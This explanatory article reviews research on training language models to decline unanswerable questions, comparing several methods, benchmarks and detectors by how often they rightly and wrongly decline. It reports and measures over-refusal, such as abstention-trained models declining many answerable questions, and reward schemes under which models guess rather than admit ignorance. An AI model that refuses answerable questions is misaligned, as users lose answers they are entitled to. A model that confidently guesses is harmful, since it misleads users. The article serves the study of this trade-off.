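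## Language models trained to decline unanswerable questions

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than picking a class, so it can respond to almost any question, including ones it has no way of getting right. Asked where a little-known politician was born, it may name a plausible city. Developers can train it to write "I don't know" instead, which researchers call abstention. The negative examples in this training are questions, and the model rejects them by writing a sentence. Like a classifier, the model may reject too much and decline questions it could have answered.

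Measuring how well a model declines unanswerable questions requires both the share of unanswerable questions it declines and the share of answerable questions it wrongly declines. The first figure means little alone, since a model that declined every question would score 100%.

### Choosing the questions

A model's own mistakes can serve as negative examples. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues ran a pretrained model on a set of training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the same questions. In the main version, the target was the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. In a second version, they replaced the answer to every question the model had got wrong with an expression such as "It is not known".

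They don't report how often the second version wrongly declined, but their other figures imply it. They tested LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Before training, it answered 41.5% correctly. After training, it answered only 44.0% of the questions, and the original model had been right on 78.5% of those, or 34.5% of the total. The remaining 7.0% are questions that the original model got right and the trained one declined. The same calculation works for subject areas left out of training:

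| Test questions | Original model wrong, trained model declined | Original model right, trained model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas as in training | 84% | 17% |
| New subject areas | 86% | 40% |

Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe declining as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. These figures support this, but the share of questions wrongly declined more than doubles. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that also found abstention hard to transfer across domains.

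The original model's mistakes are an imperfect guide to what it could answer. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the correct answer as the target for every question, raised accuracy in the familiar subject areas from 41.5% to 66.5%. The version trained to decline answered only 38.3% of all questions correctly, but it answered 5.7% wrongly, compared with 33.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The choice of which training questions to label "I don't know" affects which questions a model learns to decline. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from a pretrained model and measured unfamiliarity by the number of wrong answers. A model fine-tuned with the label on unfamiliar questions declined more often as test questions became less familiar, while one fine-tuned with the same number of labels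 on random questions declined about equally often regardless of familiarity.

One explanation for invented answers is that the model is guessing blindly. It can't easily learn individual answers to questions about things it has never encountered, but it can lower its loss by learning the response that works best for such questions on average. If the training answers to these questions are names and dates, it learns to invent names and dates. In reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, the scores determine this default response. With 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 60%. If declining also scores −3, guessing never scores worse than declining, and models trained with those scores guessed.

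Other negative examples have no correct answer for any model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Each has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on opinion, concerns recent events, doesn't make clear what the user wants or leaves out a necessary fact. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing its weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

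### Both rates before and after training

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to decline such questions and say what is missing. One problem, for instance, asks for the value of *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. They started with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples that a larger model had written. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model wrote several responses to each problem, and training made the above-average ones more likely. The scores, apart from a point for correct formatting, were:

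| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of solving a problem if it is answerable, and an 80% chance of explaining correctly what is missing if it isn't. Declining an unanswerable problem then earns 0.86 on average. If *a* is the chance that the problem is answerable, declining pays when

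0.86(1 − *a*) − *a* > 0.7*a*

which means when *a* is below 34%. Without the penalty for declining answerable problems, the limit rises to 55%, so the model should decline far more readily. The results on about 2,900 test questions from several subjects agree:

| Training | Rightly declined | Wrongly declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
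| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full training, no penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Liang and colleagues compare the last row with the first and conclude that training preserved performance on answerable questions. Rightly declined questions rose by 58.7 points, wrongly declined ones rose by only 1.6, and accuracy improved. But this kind of training also improves a model's answers, which hides the harm done by including unanswerable questions. It is fairer to compare the last row with the second, where the model was trained without them, just as outlier exposure is measured against a network trained without outliers. By that measure, including unanswerable questions lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and raised wrongly declined questions by 19.9 points.

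Whether this is a good trade depends on how many unanswerable questions users ask. Take 10,000 questions, of which 1,000 are unanswerable:

| Outcome | Trained without unanswerable questions | Trained with them (penalty of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6,075 | 5,148 |
| Wrong answer | 3,836 | 2,335 |
| Rightly declined | 44 | 681 |
| Wrongly declined | 45 | 1,836 |

The users lose 927 correct answers and avoid 1,501 wrong ones. They benefit overall if a wrong answer does at least 0.62 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If every question were answerable, they would lose 1,030 correct answers and avoid 960 wrong ones. If half were unanswerable, they would lose 515 and avoid 3,665.

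The model distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones much better than it distinguishes hard answerable questions from easy ones. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points when it declined an extra 19.9% of answerable questions, not much less than the roughly 13.5 points it would have lost by declining the same share at random.

Prompting alone can provide some of the benefit of training. When Liang and colleagues gave the original model a prompt with five worked examples, including one unanswerable question, it declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones. However, its accuracy on answerable questions was 50.4%, well below the trained model's.

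### How other models compare

The row for training without unanswerable questions resembles a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they came from, even in mathematics and science. Their reasoning often included doubts before a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable without stating this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation, which newer models have long since replaced.

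Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models, including several from 2026, on questions about the video game Minecraft. The 300 unanswerable questions concern things that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, such as copper horse armour. The other 700 have answers in older wiki pages. Each model received five passages from the older pages and could also use its own knowledge. They counted a response as correctly declining only if it said that the model lacked the information. A response claiming that copper horse armour doesn't exist didn't count, because nothing in the passages or the model's training could justify the claim.

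They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, including Trust-Align, which learned to answer only from supplied documents, and Liang and colleagues' Abstain-R1.

| Model | Rightly declined | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 27 models, with and without extended reasoning | 56.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with extended reasoning | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 4.9% |
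| Gemma 4 31B, without extended reasoning | 83.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| Abstain-R1's original model, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 87.7% | 26.9% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% |

Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model rightly declined. Without the wiki passages, the average rate fell to 17.1%, and turning on extended reasoning significantly lowered the rate for 8 of the 13 models where it is optional.

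Fine-tuning models to abstain made them decline more unanswerable questions but also more answerable ones, so it did not improve the trade-off between the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined as many questions as Abstain-R1 and wrongly declined fewer. The Trust-Align models declined most of the answerable questions, and those they declined were not much harder than average. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model scored 43.2% on the answerable questions it later declined, against 49.1% on all the answerable questions. The test is somewhat unfair to the Trust-Align models, because their training teaches them to decline whenever the supplied documents lack the answer, even if they know it. Abstain-R1 was not trained with supplied documents.

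### A separate detector

A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and add a detector that withholds doubtful answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, using three models and three sets of factual questions. All the questions have answers, so a system should decline the ones the model would get wrong. One detector samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning (semantic entropy). The other is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct.

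They set each detector's threshold so that the system answered as many questions as the abstention-trained model. The comparison covers R-Tuning and two reinforcement-learning methods, UCPO and TruthRL. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong:

| Method compared | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Model trained for accuracy, probe |
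|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

A detector on the unchanged model beat R-Tuning and UCPO but not TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues broke down the number of wrong answers:

errors after = errors before − (mistakes corrected − correct answers spoiled) − mistakes declined

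The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy, so the two methods were about equally good at choosing what to decline. TruthRL's advantage came from answering the remaining questions better. The method in the last column of the table removes that advantage by first training the model only to answer correctly and then adding a probe.

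The detector's threshold is also easy to change, so one model can be cautious with medical questions and answer more freely in a pub quiz. By contrast, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different scores for declining, the share of questions answered varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

Detectors can also fail on new data. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a detector for Qwen3-14B on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Compared with thresholding the model's own confidence, the detector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among them from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it made so many mistakes that never answering would have scored better under their penalties. Their reinforcement-learning runs, which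 used fewer questions, gave no consistent improvement.

### Where the parallel with image classifiers fails

A picture of a coffee stain is a negative example for every classifier of cats and dogs, so researchers can collect outliers once and share them. A language model's knowledge is not defined by a fixed list of classes, so a question about an obscure politician may be a negative example for one model and easy for another trained on more text. The labels that R-Tuning needs therefore apply only to the model that produced them, and further training can make them wrong. While the model is in use, a search result can also turn a question it should decline into one it should answer.

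Questions with false premises or missing facts are more like the coffee stain, since no model can give a dog's weight without being told it. But a model may be unable to tell a false premise from a gap in its knowledge, because an invented animal and one discovered last month are both absent from its training data.

A question's wording may also give little sign that it is unfamiliar to the model. Thakur and colleagues removed the names of things in the game from their questions, then trained a simple classifier to separate the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones by wording alone, and it reached an AUROC of only 57%. Detecting unfamiliar questions requires finding out what a particular model knows, while unfamiliar images can have strange textures or shapes.

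A uniform target has no direct equivalent for language models, because nobody can list every possible answer and give each the same probability. "I don't know" works more like a reject class, which can take probability from the correct answer and become the model's output instead.
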